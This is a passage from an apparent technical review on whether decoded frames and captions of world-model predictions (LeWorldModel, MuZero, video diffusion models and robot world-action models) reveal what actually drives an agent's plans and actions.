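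The search had found macro-actions that seemed to end almost exactly at the goal but passed through a poor intermediate state. Caselli and colleagues then kept the search close to macro-actions from the training data. The decoded subgoals became sharper, and success rose to 48.7 per cent, or 64.0 per cent when the agent also followed its original sequence of subgoals without replanning it.

The same decoder produced sharp pictures from some latent states and blurry ones from others, so the blur can't be due to a generally poor decoder. But the bad subgoals may have come out blurry because they were unlike anything the decoder was trained on. In that case, the blur would show that a latent state is unusual, not that the agent's plan is vague.

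The decoder's training also makes some of its sharp pictures less informative. It learned to reconstruct images from their own latent states and, with half the weight, to draw the true future image from a predicted latent state. Like FOREWARN's captioner, it can therefore learn to correct the predictor's systematic errors, so a picture can match the future well even when the predicted latent state is wrong.

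Caselli and colleagues report a structural similarity of 0.991 for images decoded from true latent states and 0.983 for those decoded from predicted states, where 1 is a perfect match. They take this as evidence that the latent states keep the visual information. However, they give no baseline score for an average image, and much of a PushT image stays the same, so values near 1 are weaker evidence than they appear.

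### When the picture and the planner disagree

A decoder can neglect numbers that barely affect the pixels, whereas LeWorldModel's cost counts all 192 numbers equally.

Suppose one candidate plan ends in a latent state that matches the goal except in ten numbers, each off by 1, and the decoder ignores those ten. Its final frame looks exactly like the decoded goal, but the latent state's squared distance from the goal is 10. A second candidate's final state is off by 0.5 in 20 numbers that the decoder uses. Its frame looks slightly wrong, but its squared distance is 5, so the planner ranks it higher. A VLM comparing the two frames with the decoded goal would choose the first plan and could not explain the planner's choice.

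The decoder can also add details it learned in training, such as the T-block's usual colour, that are missing from the latent state. Maes and colleagues found that LeWorldModel's prediction error rose significantly when an object suddenly moved to another place, but not when it changed colour. The latent state may carry little information about colour, or it may carry colour in a form that hardly affects the error. Decoding the latent states of the recoloured images would help to distinguish these explanations. If the decoder still showed the block in its old colour, the colour in its ordinary pictures would be no evidence about the latent state.

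Testing whether an agent uses a decoded feature requires an intervention, as later experiments on Sokoban agents illustrate. For planners with an explicit cost function, an engineer can easily get part of the answer by encoding two altered copies of the goal photograph, one with the block moved and one with it rotated. If the rotation hardly changes the cost of the candidate plans, the planner is not optimizing for the block's angle, even if the decoded goal shows it clearly.

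## MuZero and video diffusion models: alternatives considered but not shown

The planners built on LeWorldModel score many candidate plans and carry out one, so a decoded rollout of that plan doesn't show how it compared with the others. MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind, searches a tree of possible futures and records numbers for every branch, which can be used to work out exactly what a picture of the chosen sequence of moves omits. Video diffusion models, which turn random noise into video step by step, may also contain several possible solutions during some of those steps, but they keep no such record.

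### How MuZero searches

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained MuZero on three board games and 57 Atari games without giving it the rules. Its learned model has three parts:

- The representation function turns past observations into a latent state.
- The dynamics function takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the next latent state and the reward.
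- The prediction function takes a latent state and outputs a value and a policy, which is a probability for each action.

In training, the researchers ran the model forward five steps from recorded positions and penalised errors in its predictions of the reward, the policy and the value. The latent state did not have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to reconstruct the observation.

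Before each move, MuZero runs a fixed number of simulations, 800 in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation starts at the current state and moves down the tree. At every state s it takes the action a with the highest score

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average value from earlier simulations that took action a in state s, and P(s, a) is the action's probability under the predicted policy. N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have taken the action, and N(s) is the total for all actions in that state. The factor c is about 1.25 in searches of this size. The first term favours actions that have done well so far, and the second favours actions that have a high probability under the policy but few simulations so far.

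When a simulation reaches an action that the search has not yet tried from that state, the model predicts one new latent state and its value. The search then updates Q and N for every action on the path.

After the last simulation, MuZero samples an action with probability proportional to N(s, a)^(1/T), where N(s, a) is the action's visit count and a lower temperature T gives more weight to the most-visited action. For the Atari training games, Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered T from 1 to 0.25 as training went on.

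### Models that agree only on value

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal account of how a model can be good for planning without predicting everything. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, a model produces the Bellman update

(Tπ v)(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

where π supplies the action A, and the model supplies the reward r and the next state S′. The update is the expected reward for one step plus the discounted number for the state that follows. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

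Suppose an action in a game leads to a room with a red door, but the model predicts a room with a blue door. If every function in the set assigns both rooms the same number, and the model's rewards match the game's, the model is value equivalent to the real game. A perfect decoder would still show a blue door, so a viewer would see an error that makes no difference to planning with those functions.

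Adding policies and functions to the sets rules out more models. Grimm and colleagues calculated that with |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, the remaining models have at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) degrees of freedom. For 100 states, 4 actions, 4 policies and 10 functions, this limit is 36,000, compared with 39,600 before any restriction. If the sets include all policies and all functions, only a perfect model qualifies.

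They also proved that, of the models an agent can represent, the one that best predicts the next state may not be value equivalent, even when another is. A system that uses its limited capacity for prediction can therefore plan worse than one that predicts less. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) draws the same contrast with classical model learning, in which the model may include irrelevant aspects of the environment because it is learned without regard to how the agent will use it.

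Grimm and colleagues argue that the principle of value equivalence helps explain MuZero's success. MuZero's training only approximates value equivalence, but its latent state can still omit or misrepresent whatever does not affect rewards, values or policies.

### Why a search drops a move

An invented example shows what a picture of the chosen line can leave out. In a board game, MuZero runs 50 simulations to choose between two moves, A and B. The values are estimated chances of winning, between 0 and 1. MuZero's predicted policy gives move A a probability of 0.3 and move B 0.7.

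To keep the example simple, suppose that every simulation through A returns 0.55. The first eight simulations through B meet ordinary replies and return 0.70. The ninth meets a strong reply, R, and returns 0.10. Since R is the opponent's best reply, all later simulations through B meet it too. Applying the selection formula with c = 1.25 gives these results:

| Simulations completed | Visits to B | Average value of B | Visits to A | Average value of A |
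|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 9 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 15 | 0.42 | 10 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.34 | 30 | 0.55 |

The most-visited line begins with A. If an engineer decoded it, the frames would show A, the opponent's likely reply, and the moves after that, but not R, because R is a reply to B. A VLM might write "the player chooses A to strengthen the left side of the board", which could fairly describe what A does.

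But A's value stayed at 0.55 throughout the search, so it cannot explain the change of preference. MuZero preferred A because R made B worse. If the network had valued the positions after R at 0.70, B would have had both the higher average and the higher predicted probability, and it would have received more visits. An engineer can test this by changing those values and running the search again. The result would support a reason claim, but an engineer who saw only the frames of the chosen line would not know to run the test.

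The final draw is partly random. MuZero would still play B 40 per cent of the time with T at 1, and about 16 per cent of the time with T at 0.25. In those games, the frames would show B, and a caption that called B the better move would contradict the search.

The search also matters more in some games than in others. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained MuZero with search and then let it act from the predicted policy alone, without search. On a scale where an untrained agent scores 0 and the full agent scores 100, it scored 100.3 in the Atari game Hero and 96.8 in a simplified Pac-Man, but 55.5 in Go on a 9 × 9 board and 32.6 in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum.

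In a game like Hero, the rejected branches may do little to explain why the agent acted, because the policy would usually have done as well without them. Comparing the policy's top-ranked action with the one the search visited most would identify the moves where the search changed the top action, as it did in the invented game.

### Adding a decoder

MuZero's latent states don't have to contain a picture, so researchers who want frames have to add a decoder. Hamrick and colleagues added one in five environments. The decoder predicted pixels in two of them, a simplified Pac-Man and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In the other three, which simulated moving bodies, it predicted measurements such as joint positions.

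The reported performance was "relatively unchanged", but the agent started improving sooner in every environment except Humanoid, and the extra training let one weak variant earn rewards in Acrobot for the first time. The decoder therefore improved the model somewhat but did not change the role of planning.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added image decoders to MuZero agents for two board games and three Atari games. One of the board games was Gomoku, in which a player wins by placing five stones in a row. The researchers rated the board-game agents over 200 games against the version without a decoder, whose Elo rating they fixed at 1,000.

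| Game | Measure | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, 9 × 9 | Elo rating | 1,088.74 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | Elo rating | 1,048.96 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | Average score | 358.90 | 383.17 |
| Ms. Pacman | Average score | 4,528.70 | 3,732.80 |
| Pong | Average score | 19.65 | 20.07 |

These differences don't show that a decoder helps or harms. In Go, the ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend when the researchers varied the weight of the decoder's errors and switched a second training term on and off.

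Guei and colleagues used the decoder's errors to train the whole agent, not only the decoder, and weighted those errors 25 times as heavily in the Atari games as in the board games. Their frames therefore come from agents trained to have latent states that a decoder can turn into images. The similar scores show that such an agent can play as well as an ordinary MuZero, but not that an ordinary MuZero's latent states can be decoded into the same images. Testing that would require freezing a trained ordinary MuZero and then training a decoder on its latent states, as Maes and colleagues did with LeWorldModel.

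The researchers then compared decoded predictions with what happened 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps later. In Go and Gomoku, the stones were mostly right after a few steps and blurry after 20. The Atari frames deteriorated faster, especially for small moving objects such as the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. The model was trained to predict only five steps ahead, and beyond that the Atari predictions drifted far from the real games.

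In Breakout, the ball was missing even from frames that the decoder produced directly from encoded observations, without any prediction. Yet the agent averaged 359 points in a game that consists of hitting the ball with a paddle, so its latent state almost certainly contained some information about the ball's position that the decoder did not reproduce. A caption such as "the agent has lost track of the ball" would therefore be wrong.

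### How a search can work with wrong predictions

Guei and colleagues attribute MuZero's strength partly to averaging. In Go, its value predictions for single future states became less accurate with depth, but averaging the values along 15 or 30 predicted steps made the error much smaller, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. In Gomoku, the errors stopped growing at about 0.2.

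They add a mathematical argument that search still finds the best action if the average error shrinks towards zero. They assume it does, based on their measurements, but this doesn't hold everywhere. In Pong, averaging made no difference, which suggests the values were consistently too high or too low.

The test of larger searches also gave mixed results. More simulations made the agents stronger in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, where the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because value errors built up. The claim that search corrects the model's errors is therefore well supported for the board games, but only up to a point for Atari.

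A bad frame from deep in the tree is thus weak evidence of a bad decision, since its value may be one of hundreds in an average. The average may also differ from every value in it. In the invented game, B's final value of 0.34 averages eight results of 0.70 and twelve of 0.10, so no frame in the tree shows a future that the network valued at 0.34.

### Drawing every branch

An obvious remedy is to decode the whole tree. In the invented game, a viewer would then see B followed by R, which the chosen line omits. Guei and colleagues did this for part of a Gomoku search. They showed the true board beside the decoded one and printed the predicted policy and value for each position.

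The number of latent states MuZero produces is a practical difficulty. Atari runs at 60 frames a second and MuZero chooses an action every fourth frame, so 50 simulations per choice produce up to 750 new latent states for each second of play. A captioner would have to select among them, and the most-visited states are not always the ones that determined the action.

Many branches also show impossible events. MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root of the tree, and its search can continue after a game has ended. Of the ten positions in the Gomoku tree, five were invalid. One had a stone played on an occupied point, and others came after Black had won. The decoded boards for these positions were blurry because similar positions were rare or absent in training.

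In one of the invalid positions, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. A caption of the true board would describe a win for White, but the value estimate still correctly favoured Black, and the search treated the branch as a win for Black. The value estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of a game.

The search chooses between branches using numbers that more frames would not show. The position after R might differ from a harmless one by a single stone, and a VLM would have to be a strong player to see why that stone mattered. Printing the average value, the visit count and the policy's probability beside each frame would show that R was the problem. An engineer could also remove one branch at a time, rerun the search, and mark the branches whose removal changes the most-visited move.

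Even this display would explain only why the search moved away from B, not why the network gave the position after R a value as low as 0.10. For a simple game, the reason might be visible in the frames that follow. Otherwise, one would have to study the network itself.

### How a diffusion model makes a video

A video diffusion model starts with random numbers in place of a video's latent state and removes the noise over a series of steps. It has no search tree. In the models discussed here, each step revises all the frames together, so the last frame can influence the first. Engineers also build robot policies on video diffusion models.

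Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, studied models that solve visual puzzles by generating a video of the solution, for example a robot moving through a maze. During training, the noisy latent state is a mixture

xₛ = (1 − s)x₀ + sx₁

where x₀ is the clean latent state, x₁ is pure noise, and s is the share of noise. The network learns to predict the difference v = x₁ − x₀. At any step, an estimate of the finished video follows from

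x̂₀ = xₛ − sv

If a single number has a clean value of 2 and a noise value of −1, a mixture with 80 per cent noise is −0.4. A perfect network would predict v = −3, and the estimate of the clean value would be −0.4 + 0.8 × 3 = 2. Early in the process, real predictions are far from perfect because many videos are consistent with the noisy state.

Decoding xₛ itself mostly shows noise, so Wang and colleagues decoded the estimate x̂₀ at each step. This estimate is a calculation of where the process seems to be heading and, as they point out, not a latent state the model passes through.

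### Several candidates in one estimate

The early estimates often showed several alternative solutions or states, but the finished video showed only one. In a maze, the robot appeared on both the upper and the lower route before the upper one faded. In tic-tac-toe, marks appeared on several winning squares. In another task, a plant moved towards four layers of a shelf at once. In other tasks, incompatible states overlapped, such as all the possible rotations of an L-shaped object.

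Wang and colleagues inspected 200 examples by hand and found several paths or overlapping states in 72 per cent of them. The others were typically simpler tasks in which the model went straight to one solution. They also counted the candidate solutions visible at each step. Both counts depend on the researchers' judgement of whether a faint shape is a separate solution.

Saving and decoding the intermediate estimates can sometimes show the alternatives. A VLM given only the finished maze video would have no evidence of the upper route.

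It is less certain that the model compared the two routes. Training minimises squared error, and the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible answers. If a noisy state is equally compatible with both routes, the best estimate is a blend of them, so the model can produce a blend without any part of the network evaluating either route.

Wang and colleagues reply that ordinary blur lacks a clear structure, whereas these candidates were coherent and suited to the task. They also found more candidates in a model fine-tuned on reasoning tasks than in general video models. These observations make random artefacts an unlikely explanation, but a frame that averaged two sensible routes would also show both.

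They intervened on the model to test where the solution forms. On a benchmark of reasoning tasks, the fine-tuned model scored 0.685. Replacing the latent state of every frame with noise at a single denoising step cut the score to below 0.3. Replacing one frame with noise at every step reduced it much less. They conclude that reasoning proceeds along the denoising steps rather than from frame to frame.

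The result shows that the solution depends on information carried from step to step. But noise at one step does more damage than the loss of one frame, because it erases everything the model has computed so far, while a lost frame can be restored from its neighbours. Neither intervention removes a single candidate and leaves the others in place, so neither shows that the candidates competed.

In another, more specific experiment, they ran the model on two scenes in which it picked out different objects, then transferred the internal state of one middle layer from one run to the other. This was enough to switch the chosen object in tests on ten further kinds of object, which is evidence that this layer's state helps determine which object the model selects. A comparable experiment on routes would swap the internal states for the upper and lower routes and check whether the robot changed course.

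### When the route is settled

Later work supports the observation that several candidates appear more than the idea that the model deliberates at length. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) applied the same decoding method to a newer video model and to a model that generates text and images, and reports both separate paths and overlapping states in each. This extends the finding to another kind of model, but interpreting it involves the same difficulty with averages.

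Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, found that models commit to a route soon after denoising begins. On 163 small mazes, the locations of movement in the estimates decoded after 5 of 40 steps were on average 93 per cent similar to those in the finished video. When they added noise back and let the model continue, the new routes from the same starting noise differed by at most 25 per cent on their measure, compared with 68 per cent for routes from different starting noise.

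Most of the variety therefore came from the random starting point rather than from exploration within one run. This fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' account, but it doesn't rule out a second, fainter route in the early estimate. The similarity measure is a cosine, so if the early estimate shows the final route at full strength and a separate route of equal length at strength a, the similarity is 1/√(1 + a²). A second route at 40 per cent strength would still give 0.93.

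The models also differed. Newman and colleagues tested general video models, in which Wang and colleagues had found fewer candidates than in their fine-tuned model.

The strongest criticism concerns self-correction. Wang and colleagues describe cases in which later steps corrected a wrong early estimate. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) decoded intermediate states from four open models and labelled how the visible solution changed between selected steps.

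| Steps compared | Unrecognisable | Stable | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 69.2% | 17.9% | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| 3 to 4 | 22.2% | 70.1% | 0.9% | 6.8% |
| 10 to 20 | 0% | 75.2% | 0% | 24.8% |
| 20 to 40 | 0% | 90.6% | 0% | 9.4% |

The percentages fit a sample of 117 videos, in which case 0.9 per cent is one video. The visible solution often changed, but almost never from wrong to right. So even when the decoded estimates show a change of route, a caption such as "the model noticed its mistake and tried another route" would usually be too generous.

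The table is less informative about the earliest candidates. He and colleagues could not recognise a solution in most of the first estimates, and an overlay that one team counts as two routes might look unrecognisable to another.

*Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* (Qian, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model designed to keep several plans open. The model first generates a coarse outline of the video, deliberately leaves some noise in it, and fills in the details afterwards. Its success rate across six kinds of puzzle was 60.29 per cent, compared with 34.22 per cent for a model that generates video from beginning to end and cannot revise earlier parts. The gain shows that the design is useful, but it could come from having an outline, even if each outline contained only one plan.

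### Choosing between unfinished videos

Newman and colleagues used early commitment to build a search with explicit alternatives. Their method starts many videos from different random noise, decodes each after five steps, and scores the visible route. The scoring program uses the positions of the character, the goal and the obstacles to reward progress towards the goal and penalise time spent on obstacles. The method then finishes only the best-scoring videos.

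With 400 runs of the network, this method can examine 73 candidate routes and finish the video for one of them, whereas finishing every video would allow only 10 candidates. On the smallest mazes, the two routes with the best early scores led to success 90.7 per cent of the time, compared with 40.7 per cent for randomly chosen ones.

The finished video shows none of the other 72 routes, but here a record of the early frames and their scores would explain why the scoring program chose this one. If the runner-up crossed a frozen lake, an engineer could remove the penalty for lakes, rescore the saved routes and see whether the runner-up wins. The record would not explain why the video model produced a route across the lake from one sample of noise and a safe route from another.

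## World-action models: robots that generate a video alongside their actions

A world-action model (WAM) predicts future video together with a robot's actions. Researchers usually build one by taking a video diffusion model already trained on a large amount of web video and training it further on recordings of robots. The resulting video can look like ordinary footage, which a VLM can caption more easily than DreamerV3's 64-by-64-pixel frames. One system produces both the video and the movements, but whether a caption of the video also describes the robot's plan depends on how the actions are connected to the video.

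### Actions computed from the video

The connection between video and actions is clearest in UniPi, a system that Du, Yang and colleagues (2023) presented in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*. A video model takes the current image and a written instruction and generates future frames. A small inverse-dynamics model then estimates the actions that would produce those frames. The two models are trained separately. The inverse-dynamics model doesn't receive the instruction, so the instruction can affect the robot arm only through the video.

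In all their experiments, Du and colleagues saved computation by running the robot open-loop, meaning it carried out all the actions inferred from one video without generating another. Every movement therefore depended on that video. If an engineer replaced a video of the arm reaching for a cup with one of it reaching for a bowl, the inverse-dynamics model should output the movements for the bowl.

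The video can also explain a robot's mistakes. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, note that errors in the generated frames can carry into the actions. If the gripper in the video closes beside the cup and the real one does the same, the frames show where the failure began.

An accurate caption of a UniPi video can therefore support a plan claim, if it describes only things that affect the movement. The pattern on a tablecloth, for example, may appear in every frame without affecting the actions. To test a reason claim such as "the arm reaches for the cup to clear the table", an engineer would still have to change the instruction, regenerate the video and check whether the arm reaches for the cup.

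Some later systems tie the robot's actions less closely to the video. In *Say, Dream, and Act* (Gu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the system also generates the video first, but the action model uses it as an example "rather than strict commands". The action model also receives real camera images, so it can correct spatial errors in the video. The video always has 93 frames, however long the task takes, so it doesn't show how fast the arm will move. The robot completed 98.2 per cent of a set of simulated tasks. When its movements differ from a caption of the video, the caption may still be accurate, because the action model may have corrected for an error in the video.

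Gu and colleagues also show that a generated video can misrepresent the robot's real situation. Before adapting any video model to their robot, they asked several models for a video of the robot moving a blue block into a wooden box. One model replaced the robot's gripper with another type, probably because that type was common in its training data. Another, Wan2.2, showed the robot already holding the block, although the real gripper was empty. The caption "The robot carries the block to the box" would fit Wan2.2's video but give a false account of the robot's starting position.

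### Video and actions generated together

Many recent WAMs produce the video and the actions in a single process. In DreamZero, a model with 14 billion parameters that Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) presented in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, one network removes noise from both at the same time. The researchers write this as video prediction followed by inverse dynamics:

p(v, a | o, c) = p(v | o, c) · p(a | v, o)

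Here v is the future video, a is the actions, o is what the robot has observed so far, and c is the instruction. If the network worked this way internally, DreamZero's video would have the same role as UniPi's.

The equation doesn't establish that. Any joint distribution over videos and actions can be split into a distribution over videos and a distribution over actions given the video, or the other way round, with the actions first. The substantive assumption is that the instruction c affects the actions only through the video, which is why c is missing from the last factor. A single network that receives the instruction and produces both outputs may not satisfy this assumption.

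As evidence, Ye and colleagues also report that in examples from tasks DreamZero had never practised, the predicted actions closely matched the generated video. They also found that larger video models produced both better videos and better robot performance, and they conclude that performance is "fundamentally tied to video generation quality".

The match between video and actions supports using the video as a forecast, but it doesn't show that the video determined the actions, because one network could derive both from the current image and the instruction. The comparison of model sizes doesn't show this either. A larger network may understand the scene better, which would improve its videos and its actions even if neither affected the other. Testing whether the video affects the actions requires changing the quality of the video while keeping the network the same.

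After the robot carries out a group of actions, DreamZero replaces the predicted frames in its memory with real camera images. This stops errors from building up, and it means that a generated video can directly influence only the actions generated with it.

### Fast-WAM and robots that skip the video

Generating video is slow, so researchers have asked whether a robot needs to do it. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, separated two possible benefits of video prediction. Learning to predict video might teach the network how objects move, and generating a video before acting might give the robot foresight.

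Fast-WAM has a video part with 5 billion parameters and an action part with 1 billion. An attention mask controls which inputs each part can read. It lets the action part read the current image and the instruction but never the future video. During training, the network learns to predict both video and actions. At run time, it processes the current image once and produces the actions without generating any future video.

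WAMs therefore differ in what their actions can depend on:

| Design | What the actions can depend on at run time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Video-then-action | The finished video, sometimes with current images and the instruction | UniPi |
| Joint generation | The unfinished video at each denoising step, current images and the instruction | DreamZero |
| Action-only | Current images and the instruction | Fast-WAM |

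For a fair comparison, Yuan and colleagues built all three designs from the same components, along with a version of Fast-WAM trained without video prediction. They tested all four on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark with more than 50 tasks for two-armed robots.

| Version | Video training | Future video at run time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | None | 91.8% |
| Joint generation | Yes | Generated with the actions | 90.6% |
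| Video-then-action | Yes | Generated before the actions | 91.3% |
| Fast-WAM without video training | No | None | 83.8% |

Removing video training lowered performance by 8 points, while generating a video at run time did not improve it. The researchers conclude that video prediction may be useful mainly because of what the network learns from it.

An engineer could still run Fast-WAM's video part separately to show an observer what the robot "expects". The actions would stay the same, because the mask prevents the action part from reading that video. A caption of the video would therefore be at best a forecast, like a caption of a rollout that an engineer runs from a trained DreamerV3.

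The RoboTwin result covers familiar conditions. Half of each score comes from scenes with randomised features, but the training data included 25,000 demonstrations in randomised scenes. The test therefore provides little evidence about unfamiliar situations, where a robot most needs to work out what will happen.

### Where the future starts to matter

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) took up that question in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, a reply to Fast-WAM. They kept Fast-WAM's architecture and training settings and compared two versions, one in which the action part could read future tokens and one in which it could not. Future tokens are the positions in the network's input that stand for upcoming video. They tested both versions on LIBERO, a benchmark with four groups of ten simulated tasks for a robot arm.

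| Test | With future tokens | Without future tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| Changed conditions, such as a new camera position or lighting | 67.72% | 53.75% |
| Ten demonstrations per task instead of 40 to 50 | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| Tasks held out of training | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| Held-out tasks, with video of them but no actions | 69.90% | 5.90% |

On familiar tasks the two versions differ by less than a point, which agrees with Fast-WAM's result. The gap grows when conditions change and is largest in the last row. For that test, the researchers left one group of tasks out of the action training and trained only the video part on videos of those tasks. The videos raised success by 63.65 points when the actions could read future tokens, and by 3.80 points when they could not.

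That is good evidence that the actions depend on something the video part computes about the future. The video part was trained on the same videos in both versions, but the action part could use what it had learned only by reading the future tokens.

*iWAM*, by Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026), reports an even larger difference. They trained policies on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings, and tested them in unfamiliar environments. In simulation, Fast-WAM succeeded in 9.2 per cent of trials and a video-then-action model in 96.7 per cent. On real robots, the figures were 13.3 and 80.0 per cent. When told to put three blocks in a bowl, Fast-WAM placed at least one block in 80 per cent of trials but never all three. It also handled objects unrelated to the instruction.

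In the same environments, the video-then-action model performed well using the futures it generated. The video part alone could therefore have generated a video showing an observer the correct task while Fast-WAM's arm did something else.

### One look at pure noise

Zhou and colleagues then tested how much of the future the model has to generate. The video part of their model normally runs ten times, removing some of the noise on each pass. They stopped the video part of a trained model after a given number of passes and held its output fixed while the action part finished denoising. Nothing else changed, so this is the comparison that was missing from the evidence for DreamZero, though in a smaller model.

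On the first pass, the future tokens contain only random noise. A single pass still beat the version without future tokens by 8.2 to 89.8 points across four generalisation tests. The nine further passes, which turn the noise into a clear video, added at most 1.8 points on any test, and on one test every longer run did worse than a single pass. The experiment covered only one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

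Noise can help because the network has learned to predict the clean video from noisy tokens, the current image and the instruction. Its internal activity on the first pass therefore contains information about what is likely to happen. When the researchers trained the model with zeros in place of the noise, success on held-out tasks with video fell from 97.2 to 9.8 per cent, and learned placeholders did about as badly, at 10.6 per cent. So the benefit came from giving the video part the kind of input it had learned to denoise, not just from adding positions to the input.

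A diffusion model's first pass can't specify a particular future. It starts from pure noise, which contains no information about y, the latent state of the true future video. The best first estimate is therefore E[y | o, c], the average of the futures that are plausible given the observations o and the instruction c. The starting noise doesn't affect this average, but it does affect the finished video.

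Suppose a WAM learned from demonstrations like FOREWARN's, split evenly between grasping a cup by the handle and by the rim. Its first estimate of the video would blend the two grasps. Later passes would turn this into a clear video of one grasp, perhaps by the handle. If the action part used only the first pass, its own random starting noise could lead it to the rim. A VLM that captioned the finished video "the robot is going to take the cup by the handle" would describe the video correctly, but the robot's action would not have depended on the passes that produced the handle grasp.

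This is the situation in Simple-WAM, which Zhou and colleagues built from their finding. It runs the video part once on pure noise and never produces a video. Half of its video training also uses pure noise. Under changed conditions, it succeeded 79.5 per cent of the time, compared with 67.7 per cent for the model that generates a full video. It took 74.7 milliseconds for each group of actions, compared with 286.9 milliseconds. Engineers who want fast and reliable robots therefore have a good reason to stop generating the frames that a captioner would need.

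On a real two-armed robot, a video of a new sorting task raised Simple-WAM's success on that task from 2.2 to 87.8 per cent. The model with a full video reached 68.9 per cent, and the one without future tokens reached 10.0 per cent. All these models used the same 5-billion-parameter video model with no prior training on large robot datasets. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for larger models.

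The finding supports a narrower conclusion about models that do generate a full video. Their action part also uses the later passes, and equal success rates don't show that the actions were the same. A robot may succeed by grasping either the handle or the rim, so the later passes could affect which grasp it uses without changing the score. An engineer could test this by starting the same model from the same noise, running the video part for one pass and then for ten, and comparing the movements. If the arm takes the handle after ten passes and the rim after one, the finished video helped determine the grasp.

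One could also decode the estimate after the first pass, as researchers have done with video diffusion models that solve puzzles. The result would be closer to what Simple-WAM's actions depend on, but probably too blurry to caption reliably. It would also be incomplete, because the action part reads the network's internal features, not the estimate. Zhang and colleagues warn that such features may not reveal whether a policy uses real information about the future or only features that tend to go with the task. Probes would be more suitable here than captions, since a probe could test, for example, whether the features specify which object the gripper will touch.

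### How specific the future has to be

Kapoor and colleagues agree that a robot doesn't need a finished video, but argue that it needs enough information to distinguish one kind of future from others. On DROID, actions predicted from an ordinary single pass starting at random noise matched the demonstrated actions much less closely than actions predicted from the true future. Generating a complete video from noise hardly helped, because the video often showed a different way of doing the task than the demonstration did.

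In one of their examples, a robot picks up a pair of tongs. The gripper closes at the hinge in the demonstration, but in a video generated from random noise with the same starting image and instruction, it closes early around the arms and squeezes them shut. A policy trained on the generated video and the demonstrated actions would have to connect a picture of one grasp with the movements for another.

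Their model, *iWAM*, avoids this by working backwards from each demonstration to the noise from which the video model would generate that particular future. The action part then learns from a single pass over that noise. The video model also learns to go from noise to video in one step, so its features can differ from one noise sample to another. *iWAM* succeeded in 93.3 per cent of simulated trials, close to the video-then-action model's 96.7 per cent. On real robots, a version of it scored 85.0 per cent against 80.0, but with 60 trials each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

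The two teams' results are closer than they seem. On LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark with altered versions of the LIBERO tasks, the ordinary single pass did about as well as *iWAM*. The problem appeared with DROID's more varied recordings, where the same situation can lead to many different movements.

Captioning might work better for *iWAM* than for Simple-WAM, even though neither produces a video in use. An engineer could save the noise that *iWAM* used, generate the full video from it and caption that. If the training worked as intended, the video would show roughly the future whose features the action part received. The engineer would need to use the saved noise rather than fresh noise, as the tongs example shows. They would also need to confirm that changing the noise changes the video and the arm's movement in the same way, for instance that both switch from the handle to the rim.

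### Corrupting and reversing the imagined future

Success rates from separately trained models show whether access to the future is useful, but only indirectly how a particular model uses it. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) intervened on the generated future while the model was running and left the current image unchanged. Their paper, *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, used two designs in which the action part can read the future video.

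One intervention mixed the future latent states with fixed noise, at strengths up to 0.5. The other swapped the order of the two future latent states without changing their content. The results below are for the strongest version of each.

| Intervention and setting | Change in actions | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, both settings | Under 1% | No substantial change |
| Reversed order, familiar tasks | 2.30–2.41% | Down 6.08–11.08% |
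| Reversed order, changed conditions | 12.79–14.36% | Down 24.24–32.37% |

The actions therefore depend on the generated future, though Tang and colleagues conclude that what matters is mainly its order in time and hardly at all its exact content. This fits the finding that a single pass over noise is enough, since a rough future can contain the order of events without the details.

The result also exposes a gap in the argument from Fast-WAM, since equal or lower success doesn't prove that a robot ignores the video it generates. On familiar tasks, designs that could read the generated future did 2.33 and 4.00 per cent worse than matched designs that could not. But reversing that future changed the actions of the designs that could read it and made them fail more often, so they depended on it even though it didn't improve their performance.

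*World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 survey, counts a prediction as actionable only if it changes what the system does and leads to a better result than a matched system without it. That is a sensible test of whether a world model is worth using. To show that a prediction serves as a plan, we need to show only that it changes what the system does, because a plan can lead to a worse result.

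The experiment gives more support to captions about the order of events than to captions about fine visual detail. "The arm reaches the cup and then lifts it" describes an order of events, and the actions responded to that kind of information. "The arm grips the cup by its thin blue handle" consists mostly of details that noise could blur without much effect on the actions.

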